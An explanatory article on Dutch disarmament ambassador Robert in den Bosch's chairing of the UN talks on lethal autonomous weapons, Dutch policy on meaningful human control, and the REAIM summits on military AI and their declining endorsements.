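# Robert in den Bosch, Dutch policy and the REAIM process on military AI

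## Robert in den Bosch and the two forums on military AI

Robert in den Bosch (born 1960) is a Dutch diplomat who has been his country's disarmament ambassador in Geneva since 1 September 2022. From 2024 to 2026 he chaired the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an arms treaty. Over the same years, the Netherlands and South Korea built up a second forum, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover all military uses of artificial intelligence and end in voluntary documents. In den Bosch held an office only in the GGE, but his work also involves REAIM because it is a Dutch government project and he leads the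 Dutch delegation on disarmament at the UN General Assembly.

Robert in den Bosch studied law at Leiden and joined the foreign ministry in 1986, according to the Dutch government's *Disarmament Ambassador Robert in den Bosch*. He had worked on arms control once before his Geneva posting, at the Dutch mission to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe from 2002 to 2007, and later served as deputy head of the embassies in Kyiv and Tehran. He spent the nine years before Geneva working on NATO, first as head of the NATO desk at the defence ministry (2013–2017) and then as defence counsellor at the Dutch mission to the alliance (2017–2022). In the Dutch government's *Meet the ambassador*, an interview with his ministry, he described the move to Geneva as a change of perspective, from deterrence and defence to negotiation as a way of achieving security.

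The office covers far more than AI. In den Bosch represents the Netherlands in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states that has failed for thirty years to open negotiations on a fissile material treaty, and he leads the Dutch delegations to meetings on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. He also heads the delegation to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where all UN members vote on 60 to 70 resolutions a year. Only twelve countries keep an ambassador solely for this work. By his account, other states look to those twelve when a committee needs a chair, which partly explains how a mid-sized NATO member came to lead the talks on LAWS.

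In den Bosch said in the same interview that arms control "doesn't exactly have the wind in its sails", which he took as a reason to press on. He quoted Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary-general, as saying that such agreements are made between adversaries, not friends, and the ministry printed that line above the interview. He also recalled a negotiation over the GGE's next mandate that ran so late that the sound technician had gone home and the presentation screen began to retract. The delegates photographed the text with their phones and carried on.

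In den Bosch has argued for both patience and haste on autonomous weapons. At a 2024 conference in Vienna, he warned that "we can't work miracles" but said he was optimistic (*GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*). Briefing UN members in New York in 2025, he said he preferred a slower agreement "with everybody on board" to a quick fix with little support among the militarily significant states (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). By March 2026 he was telling Reuters that states which waited would be "overtaken by technological developments", as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. He conceded that states would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's target of a binding instrument that year, and that some might write a treaty elsewhere. His two positions are hard to reconcile because Russia and the United States, which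 are among the military powers whose support he considers essential, both oppose new binding rules.

### The convention, the expert group and the consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a framework convention with general provisions and, so far, five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. States can therefore add a protocol for a new weapon without changing the rest of the treaty. The CCW has 128 states parties, and in den Bosch stresses that they include all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack.

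The parties began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, set up the GGE in 2016 and first convened it in 2017. The group discusses the subject and reports to the treaty's members, but it does not make law. In 2023 the parties gave it a three-year mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument ...". The wording is a compromise. "Elements" are possible components of an instrument, well short of a treaty text, and "without prejudging its nature" leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's report was due at the Seventh Review Conference, the periodic meeting that takes stock of the CCW and sets new mandates. The conference met in November 2026 and agreed to start drafting an instrument but not to negotiate a binding ban, according to press and government accounts collected in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler,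 2026).

Under the consensus rule a decision passes only if no state party objects, so one government can block it. The parties to the CCW (2025) applied the rule to how the GGE works as well as to its final report. The rule also covers procedure. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the treaty's annual meeting unless the other states restricted the participation of observers, and the states ended up meeting informally for three days. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, saw this as part of a wider use of consensus to block progress. Prizeman (2026), writing for the UN disarmament office, noted that UN disarmament negotiations have traditionally sought consensus whatever their formal rules allow.

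The First Committee, by contrast, can adopt a resolution over objections. In 2024 it passed a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to the Dutch ambassador Ernst Noorman, who spoke at a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). Under a consensus rule, any one of those three objections would have defeated it. But a vote cannot commit the states that lost it, which is the reason to tolerate a consensus rule.

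### REAIM and the division of subjects

REAIM began with a summit in The Hague in 2023, hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. A Dutch report to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent describes the first summit as a place to discuss both the opportunities and the risks of military AI. Companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments, and Noorman called the process an incubator for ideas from outside government. Each summit has produced a document that states may endorse. Endorsement creates no legal obligation, and governments that stay away cannot prevent others from endorsing the document.

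REAIM covers a wider range of military AI than the GGE. The GGE deals with autonomous weapons, such as a drone that, once an operator launches it over a stretch of front, finds a vehicle, classifies it as a target and strikes it with no further human decision. REAIM also covers decision-support systems, such as a program that searches aerial footage and intercepted calls and recommends targets to an officer, who decides whether to attack each one. Such a program falls outside the GGE's mandate because a person makes the decision to strike, however much the officer relies on it. Noorman pictured the arrangement as three nested circles, with AI in general on the outside, military AI inside it and autonomous weapons in the middle.

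The software is hardly less important. Rohrbach (2026) pointed out in *Maschine am Abzug*, on the day the Review Conference opened, that AI already suggests which people armies should kill. The states in Geneva were considering whether a weapon may also make that decision and carry it out. The line between the two cases is blurred. In den Bosch asked in New York whether an operator who merely takes a device out of its box has intervened in any meaningful sense. He answered "Probably not", but did not say exactly where the line should be.

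### Dutch policy before he took the chair

The Netherlands had settled its own position, after seven years, less than three months before in den Bosch arrived in Geneva. In 2015 two official advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and its counterpart for public international law, the CAVV, proposed "meaningful human control" as the test. They argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) that such control is always essential and that people exercise much of it through decisions made before deployment. The Dutch peace organisation PAX (2016) objected that ministers considered it enough for a person to have influenced the programming, the choice of targets and the moment of activation. PAX wanted people to keep control over the selection and the attack themselves, and the government to work for a ban.

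The government rejected fully autonomous weapons. The defence minister, Henk Kamp, repeated this position to the MP Derk Boswijk on 10 December 2021, in *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2021), citing a position from 2016. The advisers now asked the government to go further and seek an international prohibition.

The AIV and CAVV had published their new advice, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), a week earlier. It distinguishes fully autonomous systems, which select and engage specific targets without human involvement, from semi-autonomous systems, which leave room for meaningful human control. Such control requires that the people deciding on an attack understand the information they have and the setting in which the weapon will operate. The laws of war oblige an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military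 gain and take precautions. The advisers held that a machine cannot apply these rules by itself, so fully autonomous weapons are already unlawful, and they urged the government to pursue an explicit ban in a new CCW protocol. They recommended regulating semi-autonomous weapons but also investing in them, because they thought the Dutch armed forces could not do without them. They also suggested strict liability, under which a state would be liable for damage caused by its weapon even if it had taken all reasonable care.

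The foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), replied to parliament on 17 June. They accepted the ban "in full" and agreed to work for regulation of what they called partially autonomous weapons, the advisers' second category. But they rejected a proposal to make publication of national weapon reviews compulsory, promised only to explore the question of state responsibility, and reserved the right to research fully autonomous weapons that an adversary might field.

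The ministers also wrote that too narrow a definition of the banned weapons would have no practical effect, while too broad a one would include the Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system. A Goalkeeper in automatic mode picks its target and fires faster than a sailor could react, so the Dutch ban has to depend on whether human judgement shaped the deployment, not simply on whether the weapon fires by itself. The ministers argued that the control required varies with the situation, with less needed against a missile approaching over open sea than in a confused fight in a crowded city. They accepted the advisers' criteria, such as the type of target and the duration and area of use, as a good basis for rules but declined to define meaningful human control. The criteria answer PAX in part, since limits on time and place constrain the weapon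 after launch. The ministers' position also left the scope of the ban unsettled, because states did not agree on where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins.

Still, the letter marked a shift in Dutch policy. The ministers sorted the countries in the debate into four groups, from those content with existing law to those wanting a sweeping ban. They wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to the second group, which would clarify the law but not commit to a prohibition. The new policy matches their description of the third group, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons and positive obligations for the rest.

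Hoekstra and Ollongren still favoured the CCW, where the major military powers sit, because they doubted that a treaty without those powers could be effective. Some states and campaigners wanted to leave the CCW, as others had done to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The same letter announced an international conference on the military use of AI, the future REAIM summit, whose scope would go beyond autonomous weapons. Some members of parliament remained uneasy about relying on the CCW. In December 2022, van Dijk and Hammelburg (2022) noted in *Motie van de leden Jasper van Dijk en Hammelburg* that the government was counting mainly on a body that decides by consensus.

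### The chair and the national delegation

In den Bosch first took part in the GGE as a national delegate. In *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva* (in den Bosch, 2023), delivered on 15 May 2023, he made his remarks "in my national capacity", meaning on behalf of his government. From 2024 he spoke for the group as its chair. A chair may propose a timetable, put questions to delegations, hold consultations between sessions, summarise the discussion and offer a draft, but may not adopt anything over an objection or widen the mandate. When the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty, in den Bosch told the meeting in New York that this went beyond the group's authority.

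In den Bosch's briefings show this restraint. In his 2024 *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*, he reported what "some delegations" and "others" had argued about whether autonomous weapons need new law. He gave no answer of his own, although his government had backed an explicit ban two years before. He did give his opinion on a more procedural point, saying that the group would do well to develop a common understanding of what LAWS are.

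The Netherlands continued to take part in the GGE with its own national positions while its ambassador, in den Bosch, chaired the group. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the Dutch government restated its national policy and called the GGE the main forum for regulation. Because in den Bosch is in the chair, colleagues speak for the country in the group; the Dutch government's *Our team* lists a deputy, Henriëtte van Gulik, and four other diplomats in the disarmament section. Outside the group, he still spoke for the Netherlands himself. On 23 October 2025 he gave the national statement on conventional weapons in the First Committee (in den Bosch, 2025, *Statement of the Kingdom of the Netherlands*). He also briefed a Dutch side event as chair that day (UNODA, *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*), so one has to check in which capacity he gave each speech.

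In den Bosch's case for a slow consensus that includes the military powers is nearly the same as the one Hoekstra and Ollongren made for staying in the CCW. But anyone chairing a CCW body would probably argue this, so the similarity is weak evidence that he was promoting Dutch policy.

At a December 2024 panel at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the moderator mistakenly introduced Noorman as chair of the GGE, and Digital Watch's summary repeats the mistake. In the transcript, Noorman names his colleague in den Bosch as the chair, and the organiser's captions in IGF's *OF 73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weopon Systems* (2024) also identify in den Bosch as chair. The summary also credits the supposed chair with warnings that states mistrust one another and that time for preventive regulation was running out. The transcript attributes those remarks to Gregor Schusterschitz, the Austrian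 ambassador, who was arguing for his government's policy of opening treaty negotiations.

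## The REAIM summits and what states endorsed

### How a summit works

The host country's foreign and defence ministries jointly run each two-day REAIM summit, and the founding governments stay involved. South Korea organised the second summit, with the Netherlands as one of four co-hosts. Spain coordinated the third with both governments, according to its foreign ministry's *Spain will host an international summit* (2025). The Dutch project goes back to a parliamentary motion of April 2019, according to a letter Hoekstra and Ollongren sent to parliament after the first summit, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023).

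About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries attended the summit in The Hague, including 80 national delegations. Outside organisations ran most of the 45 or more break-out sessions, on subjects such as drone swarms and AI in nuclear command. Governments also have their own political programme, which in Seoul was a ministerial roundtable. Companies join the discussions and also promote their products. South Korean firms demonstrated theirs in a hotel lobby in Seoul, and in A Coruña the Spanish state shipbuilder Navantia showed a digital system for warships.

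The Dutch prepared the first outcome document well before the summit. They consulted a group of countries from every region over about eighteen months and drew on talks with companies, academics and civil society. Governments then choose whether to endorse the text, and they can still do so after the summit ends.

None of the three voluntary documents sets a deadline, requires states to report their actions or assigns anyone to check. Many of the verbs are soft, such as "recognise", "encourage" and "consider". Endorsements still carry some information. In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, published in 2026 by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, the school's Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu treat them as a barometer of how far states will accept limits on military AI.

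### The Hague, February 2023

The Dutch hosts wanted to start a worldwide conversation before seeking rules. In their letter to parliament, the two ministers said their eventual goal was international agreement on norms for military AI, based on existing international law. They accepted the use of AI by armed forces, and Ollongren said at the summit that it would allow faster and better-informed decisions, protect Dutch troops and limit casualties (Government of the Netherlands, 2023).

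The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 points, the first sixteen of which are mostly shared observations. The firmest promise is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using AI. Endorsing states also accept that military staff should understand the limits of the systems they use, including biases in the data. Point 8 recognizes that armies risk falling behind if they adopt AI too slowly and causing accidental harm if they adopt it before adequate testing. The call itself is mild, inviting states to write national strategies and companies to share good practice, subject to national security and trade secrets.

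The text never mentions weapons. Critics noticed at once that it was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones, as Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

The list of endorsing countries published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including China and the United States but not Russia, India or Israel. RSIS also counts both China and the United States among the supporters in 2023, and Lee wrote in a 2024 Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, that China had endorsed the first text. However, a Reuters report of February 2026, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), described the endorsements at the first two summits as "excluding China but including the United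 States". It seems to have conflated the two summits.

The United States used the summit to put forward its own framework, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Like the Call to Action, it is voluntary, but it is a separate document with ten measures, and Washington rather than the REAIM hosts gathered support for it. Wang reported that forty-five countries joined it in November 2023, but China did not. Analysts told her that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. At The Hague, China had endorsed the Call to Action, a broad statement of concern that named no weapons, and had recommended working through the UN.

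### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea co-hosted the second summit with Britain, Singapore, Kenya and the Netherlands, according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. After the Hague summit, the Dutch government announced regional meetings to help shape the Seoul agenda. It also promised to fund courses in which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, would train officials to teach others. Reuters, in Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024), reported that 96 nations sent government representatives to the summit, and judged the new document more practical than the first.

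That document, the Blueprint for Action, appears in full in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). It has twenty paragraphs in three parts, on international security, on putting responsible AI into practice and on future governance. Paragraph 4 lists the uses that deserve most attention, which the first text did not name: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

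Press coverage focused on paragraph 5, which calls it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes this broader than a rule that a person must give the launch order. It would also cover software that processes early-warning data for a president, if its output is critical to the decision. However, the paragraph calls these decisions "sovereign" and does not specify what form the control must take.

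The language on conventional force is looser. Paragraph 9 says that people remain responsible for the use and effects of AI and can never transfer that responsibility to a machine. It also calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The word "appropriate" lets each government decide how much involvement is enough. The Dutch test of meaningful human control does not appear. Other paragraphs encourage legal reviews, confidence-building measures and better data governance, while paragraph 12 says that none of this need hamper military research.

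Sixty-one states supported the Blueprint, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). They included the United States but not China. A headline in *Computing* links China's refusal to the nuclear passage, but that passage is one of twenty paragraphs, and the refusal is also consistent with China's earlier preference for the UN.

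### A Coruña, February 2026

Spain had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025 but held it on 4 and 5 February 2026. It wanted to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*. In a speech printed in the Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), the chief of the Spanish defence staff, Teodoro López Calderón, spoke of securing "combat superiority" and of keeping people accountable for whatever an AI system does. The speech is a fair guide to the mood of these meetings, where most participants want military AI with safeguards.

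The outcome document has 28 numbered paragraphs, and the full text is in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Pathways to Action*. The first seven set the scene. The rest are recommendations, and they come closer than the earlier texts to instructions that a defence ministry could carry out. Suppose that an army wants to buy a program that recommends targets to its officers:

- Under paragraph 15, the army would test the program against requirements in proportion to its risks, and tie it to the particular uses for which it had passed those tests.
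- Paragraph 16 covers legal reviews, in which lawyers check whether a weapon, means or method of warfare that relies on AI complies with international law. States carry them out under their own laws and procedures.
- Paragraph 13 would have officers train on the program before using it in operations, so that they know its limits.
- Under paragraph 18, the army would keep audit trails, meaning records that let an investigator reconstruct how the system was built and used, and a procedure for reporting incidents.
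- Paragraph 21 encourages each government to appoint a national focal point, for example a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate all this across departments.

Paragraph 12 adds that such a program should support an officer's judgement, not replace it. The appropriate level of human involvement depends on the setting, the function, the technology and the operator's fatigue. This still sets no minimum standard, so an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds might formally comply.

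Paragraph 11 concerns AI assurance, the work of establishing that a system is reliable and secure. The signatories warn that capabilities may advance faster than assurance methods, and mention "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". The first term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and the second means AI that far exceeds them. Neither earlier document mentions either term. The programme in *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a first plenary session on general intelligence, AI agents and human control. But in paragraph 11 the signatories only call on states to anticipate fast advances, and propose no limit on putting more general systems to military use.

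The international recommendations are weaker than the national ones. States may share their policies and review methods "where consistent with national security", arrange visits to one another's centres of excellence and consider crisis-communication channels. The document omits the nuclear paragraph from the Seoul summit's text.

### The Global Commission's report

The Spanish text also draws on advice that the Dutch government had commissioned. The government launched the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) at the first summit. Its members are prominent people from politics, research, business and civil society, supported by a group of academic experts. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, acts as its secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry, according to HCSS (2026). In September 2025 the commission published *Responsible by Design*, whose main idea is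 that armed forces should build responsibility into a system from the first plans to its retirement.

As Harjani and Liu summarise them, its five core recommendations are:

1. to anchor the development and use of military AI in ethical principles and international law;
2. to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life;
3. to conclude a legally binding agreement that keeps decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control;
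4. to set up a permanent mechanism for dialogue between states;
5. to create a central network of experts that spreads knowledge and helps states build capacity.

RSIS finds only the first two of the five recommendations in the Pathways to Action. Its two researchers think the other three failed because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals and governments are slow to pay for new institutions. RSIS is a little strict in counting the fifth recommendation as absent, because paragraph 24 of the Pathways promotes regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which would do some of the work of a central network.

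Their account of the nuclear omission is sound for a binding treaty, but it explains less well why the milder 2024 wording disappeared, since the United States had endorsed that wording with the rest of the Blueprint.

HCSS is more positive and cites the mention of the report in the Pathways as proof of the commission's "direct contribution". As the commission's secretariat, it has an interest in that reading. In paragraph 4, the endorsing states only "take note" of the report, a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor rejection. But they do single out its emphasis on responsibility by design, and they recommend that approach in paragraph 9.

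### Why support fell

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 (57 on the Dutch list) | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 (61 at the close) | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 40 by 26 February, 45 on a later list | No | No |

The fairest comparison is between the number of endorsements when each summit closed, 61 in Seoul and 35 in A Coruña. Late endorsements have since narrowed the gap, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* has 45 names. Reuters and RSIS both compare the Spanish figures with a total of 85 attending states. Using that total may slightly understate the share of states that signed, because the ministry's closing statement, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible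 use of military AI* (2026), includes international organisations in its "more than 80 delegations".

Several delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu also cite poor relations between the United States and China, and a loss of momentum while the summit was delayed. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

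Afina's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Seoul text was also more concrete than its predecessor, yet it gained support overall despite losing China's. And the Spanish recommendations give a reluctant government many ways to avoid following them.

A comparison of the Dutch and Spanish lists gives the political explanation some support. Of the 57 states on the 2023 list, 24 are missing in 2026, including Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection and had the most to lose by signing a document that Washington would not. But seven of the eight Arab states on the first list are also missing, and transatlantic tension is a poor explanation for the absence of Jordan or Qatar. Twelve new states, including Ukraine, Kenya and Pakistan, partly offset the loss.

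Some observers also point to the resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly, which gave governments a second place to discuss the subject. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions to complement the summits. The resolutions were therefore not a rival project, but a government that had already voted on them in New York might still have felt less need to sign in Spain.

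### Middle powers and a fourth summit

Harjani and Liu argue that REAIM can survive without the superpowers, since two middle powers created it and such countries can sustain it. The 2026 list offers some support for this view, as it includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Turkey and Ukraine. Much of the Pathways also requires no cooperation from an adversary. A country can test its software, train its officers and keep audit trails whatever China does, and its own forces benefit if the software then fails less often.

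Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible limits but none wants to be more limited than its adversaries. Middle powers cannot remove that fear by agreeing among themselves. They can also do little about accidental escalation between the United States and China, because a crisis channel would need both countries to take part. The Dutch government's own measure of success was also more demanding than agreement among middle powers. In 2023 its ministers told parliament that the Call to Action had achieved its aim of starting a broad global dialogue, and they stressed that the US and China, "the two most important players", had joined.

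When RSIS published its analysis in February 2026, no country had offered to host another summit, although the Pathways already referred to "upcoming REAIM hosts". Kenya has since agreed to host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, the first in Africa. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced this in Geneva in June, as Etyang (2026) reported in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*. Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and is one of the newcomers on the Spanish list. Harjani and Liu had suggested that a fourth summit might need to focus on concrete safeguards rather than outcome documents. Thigo's plans are similarly practical, with an emphasis on training, institutions and applying what states have already endorsed.

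## How the Dutch chair ran the talks on autonomous weapons

In den Bosch took the chair in 2024 with a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This let governments start drafting before they settled whether the instrument would be legally binding. Those that wanted a protocol could treat each element as a future article, while those that opposed new law could treat it as a restatement of existing law or as material for a voluntary code.

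Governments never agreed on one of the two readings. On the last day of the final session, in September 2026, Türkiye said for the record that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, according to a United Nations transcript. The following week, Austria told a preparatory meeting that the same elements should now become the basis for negotiations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both governments had joined the consensus. The formula made a common text possible by postponing the hardest question to the Review Conference.

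### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch started from the proposals that states made in the first session of 2024 and in the months after it. At the second session he presented a synthesis of them, called the rolling text. From then on he circulated each version, heard objections in the formal session, consulted delegations informally and issued a revision. The formal meetings took thirty days over three years.

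In den Bosch split the text into "boxes", each on a different part of a possible instrument, so that delegations could argue about the definition without waiting for agreement on accountability. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes this arrangement at the September 2025 session. That week he issued a revised first box on Wednesday, further suggestions on Thursday and "additional thoughts" on Friday, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

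The version of the rolling text dated 18 December 2025 opens with the ground rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph provisionally and withdraw its consent if it disliked the rest. Early concessions carried little risk, but any paragraph could be reopened until the whole text was agreed.

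In den Bosch also consulted the treaty's observers, who could not block decisions. They include non-member states, international organisations and campaign groups. He explained his latest changes to them online on 28 January 2026. Acheson (2026) reported on the meeting for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

By July 2026 he had turned the text into a draft final report. When he set out his plan for the draft, Russia broadly agreed, including to keeping the structure of the group's earlier reports, according to a United Nations transcript. In den Bosch later credited the rolling text with moving delegations "from political positioning to legal, military and technological consideration". The discussion of the draft partly supports this. One delegation wanted to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations"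 and pointed out that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings (United Nations).

### Defining the weapon

The definition went through more drafts than most passages. In 2025 states argued over whether to keep the word "lethal". According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), most wanted to delete it, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on it because it appears in the group's mandate and title. The word stayed, although read literally it might exclude a system built to disable vehicles or to injure people.

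The December 2025 version defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An opening phrase that limits the definition to the scope of the CCW is in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute.

Documents listed by UNODA show that in den Bosch circulated new suggestions on the definition on 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session. The debate continued on Tuesday, when Germany, Israel, Japan and several others were still waiting to speak (United Nations). By Friday the passage, now paragraph 25, depended on the words "is capable of", and in den Bosch read out how the group understood them before it adopted the paragraph. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", he said. Under this understanding, a system's intended purpose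 or primary function did not count, and the group had considered proposals based on either but had not adopted them.

If primary function were the test, a navy could argue that a gun its crew normally fires by hand is not an autonomous weapon, even though it has an automatic mode. A test of capability rules out that argument. The definition only determines which weapons the other paragraphs apply to, so meeting it does not make the gun illegal.

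He also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase that limits the definition, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. On that reading, the definition would cover a drone that searches an area for tanks and selects on its own which ones to strike, but not a missile that officers send against one tank column they have located.

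In den Bosch called the paragraph a "working characterization", and Türkiye stressed that it did not commit states to the same understanding in future. Even so, the United States singled it out as an advance that had "long eluded us".

### From "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment"

The delegations had also spent much of 2025 discussing the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and in den Bosch wrote a background paper on it. Several states wanted to require such control at every stage of a weapon's life. The United States consistently opposed fixed formulas of this kind, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy.

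In the final wording, "control and human judgment", "human" now modifies only "judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Italy noted that they may do so "directly or indirectly". Türkiye added that nobody should read the phrase as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

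An army could therefore claim to control a weapon mainly through decisions made before launch, such as where it may search and for how long. PAX had objected to much the same reasoning in Dutch policy ten years earlier. The seemingly small change gave the United States language it could praise and left supporters of a treaty with a weaker standard than the one they had started from.

### Growing support for negotiations

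On the last day of the September 2025 session, Brazil read a statement for 42 states. They considered the rolling text unfinished but a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and invited the other parties to begin negotiating within the CCW. The statement challenged the mandate's separation of drafting from any decision on a treaty.

By the end of 2025, 46 states had taken this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Another 26 joined them at the March 2026 session, many through a statement by the African Group, and four more in September brought the total to 76. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots and has an interest in a high count, but it bases the figure on the governments' public statements.

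There are two reasons not to read too much into the number. The states supported versions that in den Bosch circulated between May 2025 and the start of the last session, before the final round of cuts. A majority also has no special power under the consensus rule. Russia spoke most often in March 2026. Of the 26 countries that spoke most, thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

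### The text of September 2026

In den Bosch was still chairing the talks when the final session opened on 31 August. On Friday 4 September, the last day of the mandate, the group had not finished, so he suspended the meeting, "stopped the clock" and told delegates to return at half past seven that evening. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially still on the last day. It probably explains why he dated the adoption to Friday, while the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement on Saturday, as AFP reported in Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

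Berendsen said 128 countries had agreed, meaning none of the treaty's members had objected. By Friday morning, 53 states had spoken on their own behalf in the formal meetings.

In den Bosch summarised the report to the preparatory meeting a few days later. Besides the definition, it contains:

- an affirmation that the laws of war apply to these weapons, along with related prohibitions and regulations;
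- a requirement of control and human judgment, so that attacks comply with the law;
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that its use and expected effects can be understood;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

Governments differ most on the prohibitions. France saw "clear prohibitions" in the text and a structure that bans some systems and regulates others. But Türkiye said that wherever the report used "must", including in the paragraph on legal reviews of weapons, it understood the word to reflect duties that each state already had. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. If Türkiye's reading is right, the report forbids only what was already illegal, such as a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. That would help explain why Russia did not object.

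Several subjects dropped out or remained unfinished. France named four:

1. legal reviews of systems that someone has modified after the first review;
2. limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission;
3. the technical details of testing and evaluation;
4. accountability in practice.

Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted much more. Its statement to in den Bosch's first session, *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. ICRC (2026) repeated the proposal for the last session. The agreed elements, as in den Bosch summarized them, include no such ban.

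The report also places few direct obligations on the companies that build the weapons, as Willemsen (2026) notes in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, an analysis for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The think tank's researchers recommend stronger technical standards and continuous legal review of modified systems, which is also on France's list. Without such review, a weapon whose software changes every few weeks could soon differ from the one the lawyers approved.

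### A breakthrough or an understatement

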